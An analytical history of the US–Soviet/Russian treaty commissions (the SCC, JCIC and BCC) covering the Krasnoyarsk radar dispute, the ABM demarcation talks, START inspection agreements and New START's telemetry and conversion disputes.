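The Soviets answered that the radar would track objects in space. If so, its location did not matter, because the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) exempted radars for space tracking and verification from the restrictions on large phased arrays. The United States had cited both purposes itself, along with early warning, when the Soviets asked in 1975 about a new American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. But Shemya is at the far end of the Aleutian chain, so that radar's location was not in doubt.

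American analysts replied that the Krasnoyarsk radar's antenna pointed towards the horizon, as an early-warning radar's must, and not up towards the orbits it was supposedly watching. Their argument appears in *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions Reagan approved for the treaty's 1988 review, which the State Department has published in Foreign Relations of the United States. The radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and it would see satellites in higher orbits only occasionally. The Soviet Union had other radars that did this better. The Krasnoyarsk radar did, however, fill a large gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and it resembled other radars that Moscow had itself described as early-warning radars.

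This was a strong case, and the Americans made it repeatedly, in the SCC and in meetings as high as those between Reagan and the Soviet general secretary. The Soviets kept denying it. By the summer of 1988 construction had slowed, but the building was still standing.

The SCC's delegations could still agree on technical rules while the radar dispute remained unresolved. In June 1985, two years into the dispute, the commissioners signed the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) on air defence radars at test ranges, an issue left over from the SA-5 problem. Each side agreed not to run air defence equipment at an ABM test range while it was launching an ABM interceptor there or a long-range missile towards the range. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forced it to do so, it would explain the circumstances within 30 days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign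 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that the commissioners signed a second text, on the 1971 agreement about the risk of nuclear war, in the same session.

At the same time, Washington was losing interest in the commission. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the SCC throughout its first term, and that accusations in the press made useful discussion there even harder. Preparation was not always good either. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) includes a note on instructions for a session due to open on 9 October, which complained that the executive branch had been "incapable" that week of dealing with the issue.

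The SCC's founding memorandum required it to meet at least twice a year, but in 1988 Reagan instructed the U.S. delegation to say that the treaty review made that year's second session unnecessary. He also told the delegates that the review should last no more than a week, and that they should avoid technical discussion and concentrate on Soviet violations.

The Soviets had proposed classifying radars by their measurable characteristics, and the U.S. delegates were to answer that such comparisons would be ambiguous. The Soviets had also proposed procedures for dismantling ABM radars at test ranges, the kind of work the SCC had done well in 1974 and 1976. The United States would reply to that proposal only after the Soviets had resolved the Krasnoyarsk and Gomel cases. In 1979 Graybeal had warned against making progress on one compliance issue depend on another.

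The Gomel case concerned two smaller radars that the Soviets had moved from the Sary Shagan test range to an electronics plant in Belarus. American officials visited the plant in December 1987, though the treaty gave them no right to, and still considered the move a violation. They relied on the 1978 agreed statement, which prohibited deploying a radar of a type "tested in an ABM mode" outside permitted ABM sites and test ranges for any purpose. The definition gave the accusation a precise legal basis, as its drafters intended, but it didn't get the Soviets to agree.

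Reagan wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings of the Krasnoyarsk radar and blow up their foundations. The American delegates were to reject an offer merely to remove the equipment, and to refuse any trade for the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which Moscow considered violations. If the Soviets would not dismantle the radar, the delegates were to sign no joint statement and to warn that the United States might declare a material breach, a legal step that could justify countermeasures.

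The two sides ended the 1988 review in Geneva without a common text. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists joint communiqués for the reviews of 1977, 1982 and 1993, but for 1988 it lists an American statement from 31 August and a Soviet one from the next day.

The denials ended a year later. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that Moscow would dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it was an open violation of the treaty. Demolition followed in the early 1990s. The usual explanation for the violation is that it saved money, because a site that complied with the treaty would have been much farther north, on permafrost and far from any railway.

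Christopher Ford, the former official who criticised New START's commission in 2010, charged that the SCC had sheltered a violator. The charge is partly true, because for six years the Soviet delegation could repeat an implausible story at session after session, and nothing in the commission's rules discouraged this. The commission had no deadline for an answer and no independent expert who could say that the antenna pointed the wrong way, which made it easy for a government to stall.

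But the SCC does not seem to have sheltered the Soviets from much. The United States had made the accusation publicly, so the confidentiality rule did not protect them from embarrassment. The Americans remained free to retaliate and chose to reserve their rights instead. Reagan also raised the radar with the Soviet general secretary, outside the SCC, and by the summer of 1988 that had not settled the matter either. The two sides were not really divided over the facts, since American analysts had measured the radar's position and angle from photographs and the Soviets knew what they were building. To settle the matter, Moscow had to give up a large and expensive installation and admit a violation, and only the political leadership could decide to do that.

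Politics also shaped American policy. The 1988 instructions barred the delegation from accepting any language suggesting that the ABM Treaty was working effectively, or that mutual vulnerability was a workable long-term basis for security. Reagan was pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that the treaty would not have let the United States deploy, so his administration had less reason to want a quiet settlement than the one Graybeal served.

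The most important pressure probably came from outside the commission. The Americans told Moscow that they could not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted one. A political explanation is therefore more convincing than Ford's charge, though Ford has a point about delay. A commission with better rules might have exposed the weakness of the Soviet story sooner, but it could not have made the Soviets tear down the radar.

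### Where does missile defence begin?

The second failure began with a question that looked more technical, about which missile defences the ABM Treaty covered. The treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, which could reach from one superpower to the other, but not defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre missile defences. It gave no figure for where one ended and the other began, and by the 1990s the United States was developing theatre defences fast enough to raise the question.

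The Clinton administration opened talks in the SCC in November 1993 to seek confirmation that its new systems were legal. Russia feared that the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles and so weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

The negotiators chose limits on speed and range, which each side could measure during flight tests. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about five kilometres per second, while an intercontinental missile reaches about seven. A defence tested only against slower targets is less likely to work against faster ones. Interceptor speed also matters, since a faster interceptor can defend a larger area. The table shows the result as *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* (Cerniello, 1997)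 describes it.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Interceptors above 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Test targets | No faster than 5 km/s and no range above 3,500 km | Same |
| Deployment | Permitted if tests stay within those limits | Each state decides for itself whether the system complies with the ABM Treaty, but none may develop, test or deploy interceptors based in space |
| Examples | US Army's THAAD; Russia's SA-12 | US Navy's Theater Wide Defense |

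The figures settled whether the treaty allowed slower interceptors, but the parties did not agree on whether it allowed faster ones, which worried Russia most. They agreed only on how to test the faster interceptors and not to base them in space. The United States had already declared that its fast naval system complied. The parties promised to exchange information on their plans every year, and a separate agreement added measures such as advance notice of test launches. Russia would have learned more about American systems from these measures but would have had no say over them.

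The SCC delegations could settle the rule for slower interceptors themselves, but they needed their presidents to resolve the dispute over faster ones. By October 1996 the delegations had finished the statement on slower interceptors and three other texts, and the governments had arranged a signing ceremony in Geneva. Russia cancelled at the last minute, saying that it would not sign the rule for slower interceptors until there was one for faster ones. Clinton and Yeltsin then agreed on the main principles at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. The delegations had argued for more than three years, but with these principles settled they finished the text in five months, by 21 August.

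The other large issue was who belonged to the treaty, since the Soviet Union, one of its two parties, no longer existed. A memorandum on succession named the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the parties, and allowed the four former Soviet republics a single defence site between them. The SCC also received new regulations to suit five members.

Ministers from the five states signed the agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. According to an official account reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the American and Russian ministers also signed START II documents that day, including a protocol intended to ease Russian worries about the cost of dismantling weapons. The missile defence agreements were thus part of a larger bargain, which gave each legislature more to object to.

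All five states had to approve the texts under their own constitutional procedures before they could enter into force. When the negotiators finished, Cerniello already doubted that all five would do so. The Duma distrusted American missile defence and might find the limits too loose, while many US senators opposed any limits on theatre defences. Some also disliked the succession memorandum because a treaty with five parties would be almost impossible to amend.

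The Clinton administration never submitted the agreements to the Senate, where it expected to lose. In 2000 the Duma tied START II to them, so START II stalled as well. By then the administration had drafted a protocol to the ABM Treaty that would permit a limited defence of the whole United States, but Russia would not accept it. For Americans who wanted such a defence, the main question was no longer where to draw the line between theatre and strategic systems.

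The 1978 agreed statement also interpreted Article VI and decided what certain radars could do, but it applied from the day two commissioners initialled it. The 1997 statements needed the approval of five states. Part of the difference is legal, since the 1997 package also changed who the parties were and created new duties to share information. But senators were also far more interested in missile defence in 1997 than they had been in radar instruments in 1978, which made it much harder to proceed without the Senate. How far a commission can go without a legislature's approval may depend on how controversial the subject is, as well as on the wording of the commission's mandate.

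On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave formal notice that the United States would leave the treaty. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the notice went to Russia and three other former Soviet republics. However, the memorandum that would have made those three republics parties to the treaty had never come into force.

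## How did the START commission revise inspections?

Delegations to the JCIC, the START commission, began correcting the treaty's long inspection protocol more than two years before inspectors could use it.

The US State Department's collection *START Treaty JCIC Agreements* contains seven agreements from 1992, eight from 1993 and seven from 1994, all signed before START entered into force on 5 December 1994. Agreement 3, which corrected site coordinates, is confidential and probably also dates from October 1992. The numbering had reached 56 by October 2009, so the parties signed about 33 more during the treaty's fifteen years in force, or roughly two a year.

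They also produced one joint statement in 1991, six in 1992 and at least five in 1993, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. A cable on Scoop shows that the joint statements had reached number 39 by November 2005.

Much of the work came early, presumably because officials preparing for inspections were going through the protocol line by line and because the Soviet Union had broken up five months after signing it. The later agreements cover many subjects. A US Department of Defense list of titles includes two on American aircraft that could carry inspectors, one on how to weigh missiles, one on settling accounts and two on destroying mobile missiles in phases.

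### The forms of document

The delegations had several ways of recording what they decided, and they usually chose the lightest one that would do.

| Document | Main use | How the parties adopted it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered agreement | Replacing or adding treaty text | Signature, and the consent of every party | Agreement 13 (1993), on waters around submarine bases |
| Joint statement | Recording a shared understanding of a rule | Initials, and the consent of every party | Joint Statement 8 (1993), on marking training missiles |
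| Joint statement in the "S" series | Moving the boundary of one inspected site | Initials, with a classified site diagram attached | S-1 (1996), on the Teykovo missile base |
| Coordinated plenary statement | Describing a practice that the parties had agreed on | Each party made its own version of the statement at the end of a session | Statement of 1995 on telling Minuteman missiles apart |
| Unilateral plenary statement | Giving one side's view, or announcing a change to its own weapons | One party acted alone | American notice of 1996 about covers on B-1B bombers |

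An agreement identified a sentence or paragraph in one of the treaty's protocols and set out the words that would replace it. After a few years, an inspector needed a text that included all the changes. The Federation of American Scientists has posted a copy of the notification rules in which a reference to Agreement 37 follows the words that the agreement added. Those words allowed a party to report in the six-monthly data exchange that an annex had not changed and leave out the data.

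A joint statement was usually shorter and did not change the treaty text, but it could still bind the parties. Under Joint Statement 5 of November 1992, a government consented to an agreement recorded in a joint statement by initialling the statement. Some joint statements covered very small details. Joint Statement 6 fixed when a right began if the treaty said it would begin a certain number of days after an event. The parties would start counting on the day after the event, and the right would begin at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of the last day.

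Coordinated plenary statements seem to have been the least formal documents that all the parties shared. Joint Statement 5 had no rule on consent for them, and their usual verbs are "note", "understand" and "intend". They still had practical effects. The parties used one in December 1995 to create the "S" series, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents*. In October 1996 they used another to confirm that telemetry tapes were free, but that bills already paid would stand, according to the US Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statements by the United States Representative* (1996).

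### When one treaty partner became four

After the Soviet break-up, the JCIC had five members instead of two. If all five had needed to sign every agreement on the same day, one missing delegation could have delayed a correction to a flight route. Agreement 1 dealt with this in five steps, set out in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol*.

1. At least two parties sign an agreement, and one of them must be the United States.
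2. The United States sends the text to the parties that did not sign.
3. Each of those parties has 30 days after receiving it to send the others a diplomatic note. The note either accepts the agreement or explains the party's objections.
4. A party that sends no note by the deadline is bound, as if it had accepted.
5. The agreement enters into force once all five parties have consented, unless they choose a later date.

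Any signatory could exempt a particular agreement from the fourth step, so that silence would not count as consent. The signatory had to give its reasons during the same session, and the United States then passed them on with the agreement's text. This was a sensible safeguard when a signatory wanted every government's explicit commitment.

The parties kept unanimity, since one objection was enough to stop an agreement from entering into force. But under Agreement 1, a government could no longer block a decision by ignoring it, as it can under an ordinary unanimity rule. It had to put its objections in writing and, unless the others resolved them first, attend the next session.

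The rules still treated START as a treaty with two sides. An agreement could take effect without a Russian signature, but not without an American one. The United States could demand a special session to raise urgent concerns about any of the four successor states, but those states could demand one only about the United States. Each of the four could also authorise another to represent it at a session.

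A government that consented tacitly, by staying silent until the deadline passed, was mostly agreeing not to block the agreement. The delegations explained what silence meant in Joint Statement 2, which they initialled on the day they signed Agreement 1. In the circumstances existing when the others signed, the silent party did not have to carry out the practical activities in the agreement. It was also not responsible if the signatories failed to carry out theirs.

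The parties soon relied on these rules. All five parties signed eleven of the 22 published agreements from 1992 to 1994. The other eleven, all from between November 1992 and November 1993, had two to four signatures, and six of them had only two. The texts do not record whether the remaining governments sent notes of acceptance or let the 30 days run out, so it is impossible to say how often tacit consent bound anyone.

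Representatives who were present did not always sign every agreement. On 14 October 1993, the Belarusian and Ukrainian representatives each signed some agreements but not others. Only the United States and Russia signed the agreement on submarine bases, as all of the bases on the former Soviet side were in Russia. The agreement on displaying part of a missile at a Ukrainian factory was signed only by the United States and Ukraine. It seems that the governments with a practical interest sometimes worked out an agreement and the others allowed it. By 1994 all five parties were signing every agreement again.

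Agreement 1 also introduced temporary observance, which let the parties that had accepted an agreement start following it before the last consent arrived. They had to decide case by case whether to do this, and temporary observance lasted for an agreed period or until the agreement entered into force.

This was separate from provisional application, which the parties used because START was not yet in force. Agreement 1, for example, applied provisionally from the day of signature until 31 July 1993, and any party could end its provisional application by notifying the others. Without provisional application, the new rules on consent could not have taken effect until START entered into force.

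### Corrections, large and small

Agreement 2, signed on the same day as Agreement 1, consisted entirely of "corrections". The smallest replaced the Russian word *lyuboye* in the inspection protocol with *kakoye-libo*. Both normally translate as "any", but the first is closer to "whichever you like" and the second to "any at all". Because the English and Russian texts had equal authority, a careless word in either could leave the two sides with different rules.

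Other corrections changed the data. The Soviet total for undeployed mobile missiles rose from 60 to 66, though six of them were actually a silo version, as noted in a footnote. The American total for training launchers fell from 11 to 10.

Some of the corrections changed what inspectors could do. One dealt with what could leave a bomber base during an inspection. Bombers of the types based there had to stay, except for test aircraft and types never used to flight-test a long-range nuclear cruise missile. At several kinds of base, closed vehicles and containers big enough to hold the host's smallest such missile had to stay inside the weapons storage area. Without these rules, the host could have removed evidence during the inspection.

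Another correction exempted silo training launchers from inspection altogether. In Joint Statement 3 the parties acknowledged this as one of the "few exceptions" to the general rule that inspectors could examine everything inside a site's boundary. The exemption probably did little harm, since crews use such launchers for practice, but it was more than a correction, so labels of this kind are a poor guide to a change's importance.

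The delegations sometimes had to correct their own changes before any inspector had worked under them. They rewrote the paragraph on inspecting test ranges in October 1992 and replaced it again in October 1994. Under the 1994 version, the host did not have to remove missiles from soft-site launchers, which are fixed launchers outside silos. The delegations also changed the paragraph on flight routes for inspection aircraft twice, in November 1992 and October 1993.

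The first change to the flight routes also allowed each party to alter the routes over its own territory by giving 30 days' notice, so the commission did not have to approve each alteration. The second change followed from the Soviet break-up. American inspectors now had to reach four countries, so Belarus set up a point of entry at Minsk, Kazakhstan at Almaty and Ukraine at Kiev, while Russia kept Moscow and Ulan Ude. An American plane could fly on from one country to the next only along agreed routes, and only if it had arrived from the right direction.

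Much of the rest dealt with logistics. A cargo flight supplying a permanent monitoring post could carry 3,000 kilograms. If a host had to postpone the destruction of a missile at the last minute, it could report the delay up to 12 hours after the scheduled date. Diplomats who wanted to meet their inspectors at Travis Air Force Base in California had to have their names telephoned to Washington four hours before the plane landed. The parties wrote down these details because disputes over logistics, like disputes over warheads, could delay an inspection.

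The agreements also determined what the public could learn. Agreement 17 of May 1994 sorted the treaty's notifications, which by then had 147 numbered formats, into groups. The recipient could publish the contents of most notifications three months after the activity they covered ended, but the sender could keep others secret for longer. Neither side could ever release the names and passport numbers of individuals or the coordinates of the other's sites.

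### Telling one missile from another

Inspectors counting missiles had to distinguish them from the inert models that both sides used to train crews, which looked like real missiles. Agreement 2 gave inspectors the right to confirm that a declared training model was one, but included no method for doing so. Six months later, Joint Statement 8 provided the method by listing physical marks for each type.

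Models of the American Peacekeeper, Poseidon and Trident missiles had a hole at least 25 millimetres wide, drilled through the casing of the first-stage motor and into the dummy propellant. Minuteman models had a triangular notch at least ten centimetres high in one of the nozzles. Russian SS-24 and SS-25 missiles travelled inside launch canisters, so their models had two holes in the canister and a third in the motor casing behind one of them. Most models of Russian submarine missiles either had no nozzle on the first stage or had two holes drilled through it.

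The marks are inexpensive, and an inspector can check them with a ruler. Faking them to pass off a real missile as a model would be hard, because it would require drilling into the missile's engine. The host had to give inspectors a photograph of each mark by the first inspection that depended on it. Either side could declare other marks later, but these were open to discussion in the JCIC. In May 1996 the United States accepted one such addition, for models of two Russian submarine missiles that had a training nozzle attached.

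The American Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles used the same first stage, so an inspector who saw a first stage in storage could not tell which missile it belonged to. The United States put permanent decals with the numeral II or III on the motor casings. In a coordinated plenary statement of December 1995, the parties recorded that inspectors could use the decals when checking the number of stages against the declaration.

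A decal is much weaker evidence than a hole in an engine, since the host can print whatever it likes. It was probably good enough here because undeployed missiles of these types had no numerical limit. The parties seem to have demanded stronger proof where a false label would have helped the host more.

Agreement 7 of April 1993 set up a more elaborate check because the United States wanted to confirm the size of the first stages of four types of Russian submarine missile. When Russia began destroying each type, it would show American inspectors one missile of that type. The inspectors would first measure the complete missile to confirm what it was. Russia could then separate the first stage out of their sight, using the missile's own explosive devices.

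To rule out a switch, the inspectors could check beforehand that the room held no other first stage and watch every exit during the separation. Afterwards they measured the stage. Russia did not have to reveal how its missile came apart, and the Americans could still be confident they were measuring the right stage. If the measurements matched the declared data, Russia did not have to repeat the exhibition.

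New missiles led to a similar arrangement. On 18 October 1993 Russia declared a new variant of its RS-12M missile, and on 4 November the United States and Russia signed Agreement 16, which let up to 15 American inspectors examine it before START was in force. The parties then used the measurements to revise the size criteria, the dimensions that helped inspectors decide whether a container or vehicle could hold a missile. They signed that revision, Agreement 22, on 13 October 1994.

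The parties also planned for a possible delay in Ukraine's exhibition of the first stage of the silo-based SS-24. If Ukraine had not completed the exhibition within 30 days after START entered into force, inspectors would use a default length of 8.0 metres and diameter of 2.3 metres until it did. The United States would pay Ukraine $60,000 for the exhibition.

The commission continued this work in its last years. Documents in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005) show that the parties completed two agreements and two joint statements on 7 June 2005 in connection with the Bulava, a new Russian submarine missile. Judging by their titles, the agreements concern submarine missiles in launch canisters. In December 2007 the delegations discussed a launcher for testing the RS-24, the missile that Russia had agreed to mark with a red box. The US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary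 Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) records Russia's declaration that it only had to replace cabling and some boxes of equipment to convert the launcher from an older missile.

### Where inspectors could look

The boundary on each site's diagram determined what inspectors could see. At a submarine base, a host that knew an inspection was coming might send a submarine to sea before the team arrived. Agreement 13 of October 1993 therefore required each side to draw arcs with a radius of five kilometres from the coastline of each base. Within an hour after the time for naming the site, the host had to stop moving missile submarines out of the waters within these arcs, and could not start putting one into dry dock.

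On Russia's northern coast, the arcs around two neighbouring bases, Yagel'naya and Olen'ya, overlapped. Under the rule as written, an inspection at one base could have restricted submarines at the other. Joint Statement 11, which the American and Russian representatives initialled on the same day as the agreement, separated the two zones where the arcs met, so that an inspection at either base would not restrict submarines at the other.

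The parties described this joint statement as an "exception" to Agreement 13, so it did more than record an understanding. They apparently chose a joint statement over an agreement because the exception concerned only two bases and left the general rule intact. In practice, the two kinds of document sometimes differed in scope rather than legal force.

The parties also had to redraw boundaries on land as the forces shrank and bases closed buildings or gave up territory. They added general rules for this to the treaty's data annex, apparently through Agreement 29, and used the "S" series of joint statements for individual sites. The first statement, in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)*, dates from 8 May 1996 and concerns the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a Russian base for road-mobile missiles. Representatives of all five parties initialled it.

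The Teykovo statement replaced a diagram from March 1995 with a new one. Areas left out of the new diagram were no longer subject to inspection unless they lay within the boundary of another inspected site. The new boundary took effect only after Russia had sent a formal notification and the statement had entered into force. Later statements used almost the same wording, so the delegations could handle many sites at once.

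On 17 June 1997, the START commission announced that it had completed "several" joint statements and one agreement during a session of about five weeks. Disarmament Diplomacy's *START I Commission Agrees New Implementation Arrangements* (1997) cited reports of 13 documents in total and explained that most of them allowed a smaller inspected area once a facility was certified free of nuclear weapons and related equipment. At least nine of the documents changed site boundaries. Six of these covered American sites, including the missile bases at Malmstrom, Grand Forks and Ellsworth, two covered Pavlograd in Ukraine, and one covered a Russian bomber base at Ryazan'.

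Each of these changes reduced the area open to inspectors, and repeated changes of this kind could gradually weaken a treaty. The main protection against this was the requirement that all five parties consent to every site. As a further protection at Pavlograd, Ukraine declared that the areas being removed from one inspected facility met the treaty's conditions for removal, and stated that the structures there would remain part of a neighbouring facility, where inspectors could still examine them. Outsiders cannot judge how much area inspectors lost overall, because the diagrams are classified.

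### Complaints in both directions

Inspections also produced complaints, and both sides recorded their views at the closing meeting of a session. The American statement of 12 December 1995, from the first full year of inspections, shows how varied the complaints were. The United States had objected that Russia was flying inspectors in AN-12 aircraft not equipped for passengers, and considered the matter settled after Russia promised to stop. Russian inspectors had noticed a Poseidon missile at a museum in the Washington Navy Yard, which was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980 and that the United States had forgotten to list.

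The parties could settle many of these matters by adding a line to the data or letting the people on site work out a method. For instance, they had disagreed about how to measure the height of the shelters for Russia's rail-mobile missiles. Russia confirmed that the declared height should extend to the highest point, and the United States accepted a Russian proposal that inspectors and their escorts choose the best way to measure it on site.

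The Minuteman I issue was harder to resolve. The missile was the oldest American long-range missile, and only 26 first stages were left by May 1996. They had the same dimensions as the first stages of the Minuteman II and III. The United States classified the Minuteman I as a "former type", reported the number and location of the stages every six months, and put decals on them. Russia accepted the classification but, according to the Americans, still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III.

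The American delegation called this illogical and pointed out that the disagreement had "no practical consequences", because neither missile was subject to a numerical limit when not deployed. Both points seem fair. The Russians may have worried about setting a precedent for relabeling other missiles, but the American statement does not give their reasons.

Sometimes a party announced a change without asking the others for consent. In May 1996, for example, the United States told the other parties that it was changing the covers over the points on its B-1B bombers where weapon pylons could be attached, because a design fault made the old covers unsafe. Inspectors would see a drain hole and a missing strip of sealant, so the United States described both in advance. It also said it would do some of the work at operational bases, instead of only at the usual repair plant, to finish within about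 six months.

Other issues took longer than a session. In June 1997 the United States and Ukraine had drafted but not finished a document on how to measure SS-24 missiles with a coupling device attached. The Americans urged Ukraine to let inspectors make the measurements anyway until the next session. The United States and Russia were still arguing about how much inspectors could see of the warheads on some American missiles.

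These statements often end with the United States saying that it considers an issue resolved, but Russia may not have agreed. They also date from the treaty's early years, so they do not show which complaints were still open when START expired in December 2009, or how long the oldest had lasted. They do show that the commission could keep making routine changes while some disputes continued. At its June 1997 session, for example, the commission produced its batch of boundary changes in the same weeks as the arguments over warhead inspections.

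### Closing the post at Votkinsk

The commission's last known agreement dealt with ending American monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. American monitors had long lived beside the factory, first under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and then under START. Their right to be there would end when START expired on 5 December 2009. The five parties had met in November 2008 to consider extending the treaty, as START required, but the US State Department (2008) stressed that they did not have to reach a decision.

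American and Russian representatives signed Agreement 56 in Geneva, where the two governments were negotiating New START. The text in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) is dated 20 October 2009. The monitors had to write a final report, stop work and leave Russia by the day START expired. The United States had to remove its property or hand it over in a safe and usable condition. Five buildings went back to Russia, including the headquarters, which the Americans called the Roosevelt Building, and residences named after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln.

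The two sides tried to settle in advance the disputes that a move can cause. Monitors and escorts would draw up a three-part list of what would leave, what the Americans would transfer and which buildings they would return. The Americans had to request packing equipment at least ten days ahead, and the Russians had to answer at least five days ahead. Russian experts could examine everything before it left, and the monitors could watch. Russia would not tax the property it received, and equipment that both sides had kept under a "dual key" system would normally go back to the United States.

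The procedures of 1992 still mattered because time was short. The United States gave the text of the agreement to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 20 October. If those three states used all 30 days, the agreement could not enter into force until 19 November, leaving 16 days to empty a post that Americans had occupied for about two decades. The United States and Russia therefore agreed to observe the agreement temporarily from the date of signature, which gave them more than six weeks.

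Temporary observance had one weakness, which was that Belarus had not signed the agreement and was not observing it early. The trucks leaving Votkinsk had to cross Belarus and be out of the country by the day START expired. The parties already had arrangements for the trucks in letters from 2002 and 2005. The American and Russian representatives updated these on the day they signed the agreement, but their governments still depended on Belarus to cooperate for that part of the journey.

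## What did the New START commission change, and why did it stop meeting?

The American and Russian delegations to the BCC, New START's commission, signed eight numbered agreements in fifteen years, whereas the JCIC's numbering had reached 56. They probably had less to correct, since New START had two parties instead of five and its negotiators could draw on long experience with START. But the BCC also did not meet during the treaty's last four years.

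| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2011 | Joint Statement 1 | When an inspection team counts as having arrived |
| 7 February 2012 | Agreements 1 and 2 | Demonstrations of telemetry equipment; which part of a flight the data must cover |
| 21 September 2012 | Agreements 3 and 4 | Buying telemetry playback equipment; equipment that detects tampering |
| 21 November 2013 | Coordinated plenary statement | How to display a submarine missile's identification number |
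| 28 February 2014 | Agreement 5 | An extra measurement during inspections of Trident II missiles |
| 20 October 2015 | Agreement 6 | The deadline for the yearly discussion of telemetry |
| 11 April 2017 | Agreement 7 | American radiation detectors |
| 24 October 2017 | Agreement 8 | Dates for the exchange of data in 2018 |

In March 2026, a month after New START expired, the Pentagon's collection of agreements the Bilateral Consultative Commission signed still ended with Agreement 8. Five of the eight concern equipment and measurement. The other three and the two statements settled matters of data and routine.

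### Arrival times, signs and flight data

Inspectors flying into the other country had four hours at the point of entry to hand over certain notifications, presumably including the name of the site they wanted to inspect. The treaty apparently left it unclear when the four hours began. The Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed in *Joint Statement Number 1* (2011) to start the clock when the team reached the airport room where its hosts would examine its equipment, so a long wait on the tarmac would not use up any of the time. If the team returned to the point of entry to begin a second inspection, the clock would start when it reached a place there that the hosts had chosen. The team would write the start time in its inspection report so that both sides could refer to the same figure if they later disagreed.

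In November 2013 the delegations settled how hosts could show a submarine missile's identification number "directly on" its launcher during a warhead count. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013) records their understanding that a sign on a stand or cone next to the hatch was enough. If the hosts put up a temporary shelter over the launcher for the inspection, the number also had to be visible inside the shelter.

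The delegations read "directly on" loosely when they allowed a sign beside a hatch. But inspectors needed the number only to match the missile with the declared data, and a sign let them do that.

Agreement 2 defined which part of a test flight had to be covered by the telemetry that one side shared with the other. The recording had to begin when the first-stage motor ignited. It could end with the command that separated the last stage from the "self-contained dispensing mechanism", usually called the bus, which carries and releases the warheads. If the missile was carrying another object into the upper atmosphere or space, the recording could end with the command that released the first such object. If the missile went out of control before then, the recording could end one second later, or sooner if the signal disappeared at the same time.

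Each side thus had to share data on a missile's powered flight but not on what the bus did afterwards, which would probably reveal the most about how many warheads the missile could deliver. The side providing the data also had to explain where each measurement appeared in the recording, and describe the separation command well enough for the other side to find it. The recipient could then check for itself that the recording ran to the agreed point.

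### How many launches a year?

Each year the delegations set the number of launches, which had to be the same for both sides and could not exceed the treaty's limit of five.

The delegations agreed that each side would share telemetry from one of its 2011 launches. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, called this a bad precedent and another concession to Russian demands. It argued that Russia would probably share data from tests of its ageing missiles and not its new ones. It also argued that because New START let each side encrypt the telemetry from its other flights, the United States could pick up those signals but not read them, and so would know less about new Russian missiles than before.

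The prediction about precedent was right, since one launch a year became the usual practice. But five was only the maximum, so the delegations broke no rule by choosing one. Losing the other telemetry also mattered less than it would have under START, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and relied partly on flight data to check that number. Under New START, inspectors counted the reentry vehicles on a missile directly. Telemetry mainly helped each side estimate how many warheads the other could add if it left the treaty, the danger that worried the critics.

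The yearly decision also gave the commission a deadline. The protocol originally required the two sides to discuss telemetry within 65 days of the start of the year, or by early March. Agreement 6 replaced one sentence to allow 120 days, or until the end of April. The agreement gives no reason, but the two sides may have wanted a deadline that fit the commission's calendar. According to the State Department's note on the *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty*, the delegations met from 6 to 19 February in 2013 and signed that year's decision on the last day. In 2017 their first session began on 29 March, after the old deadline would have passed.

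The later deadline made meetings easier to arrange, but the delegations still had to meet and agree each year before the parties could exchange any data.

### The dispute over converted launchers

The commissioners signed Agreement 8 on the last day of a session that began on 11 October 2017, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. This one-off agreement ended a reporting period early, on 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect. The next report therefore had to cover nearly seven months, up to 31 August.

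The two sides had agreed on a date for the count but not on what it should include. In February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry noted the American announcement that the United States was within the limits. But according to TASS, the ministry complained that part of the reduction came from converting launchers and B-52H bombers in a way that Russia could not confirm.

New START allowed each side to convert launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The owner had to make a launcher incapable of launching long-range missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. The United States converted 41 bombers and 56 Trident II launchers, four on each of its fourteen missile submarines. On the submarines, the navy apparently removed the gas generators that push a missile from its tube and bolted the hatches shut. The protocol let the owner choose among methods,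 but the other side had to be able to confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration.

Russia's main worry was that the Americans could reverse the conversion of their launchers and bombers. In October 2018 the ministry said of the American totals, "We cannot verify that", according to TASS. In February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told reporters that Washington had stonewalled Russia's requests for a verifiable way to rule out reconversion. In the worst case, he said, the converted launchers and bombers could carry 1,286 warheads (MPR News, 2019).

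Ryabkov must have been assuming heavily loaded bombers to reach that figure. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, and on that basis each of the 56 Tridents would have to carry more than 22 warheads, far more than the missile can hold. He was describing what the Americans could do after leaving the treaty, not what they had deployed.

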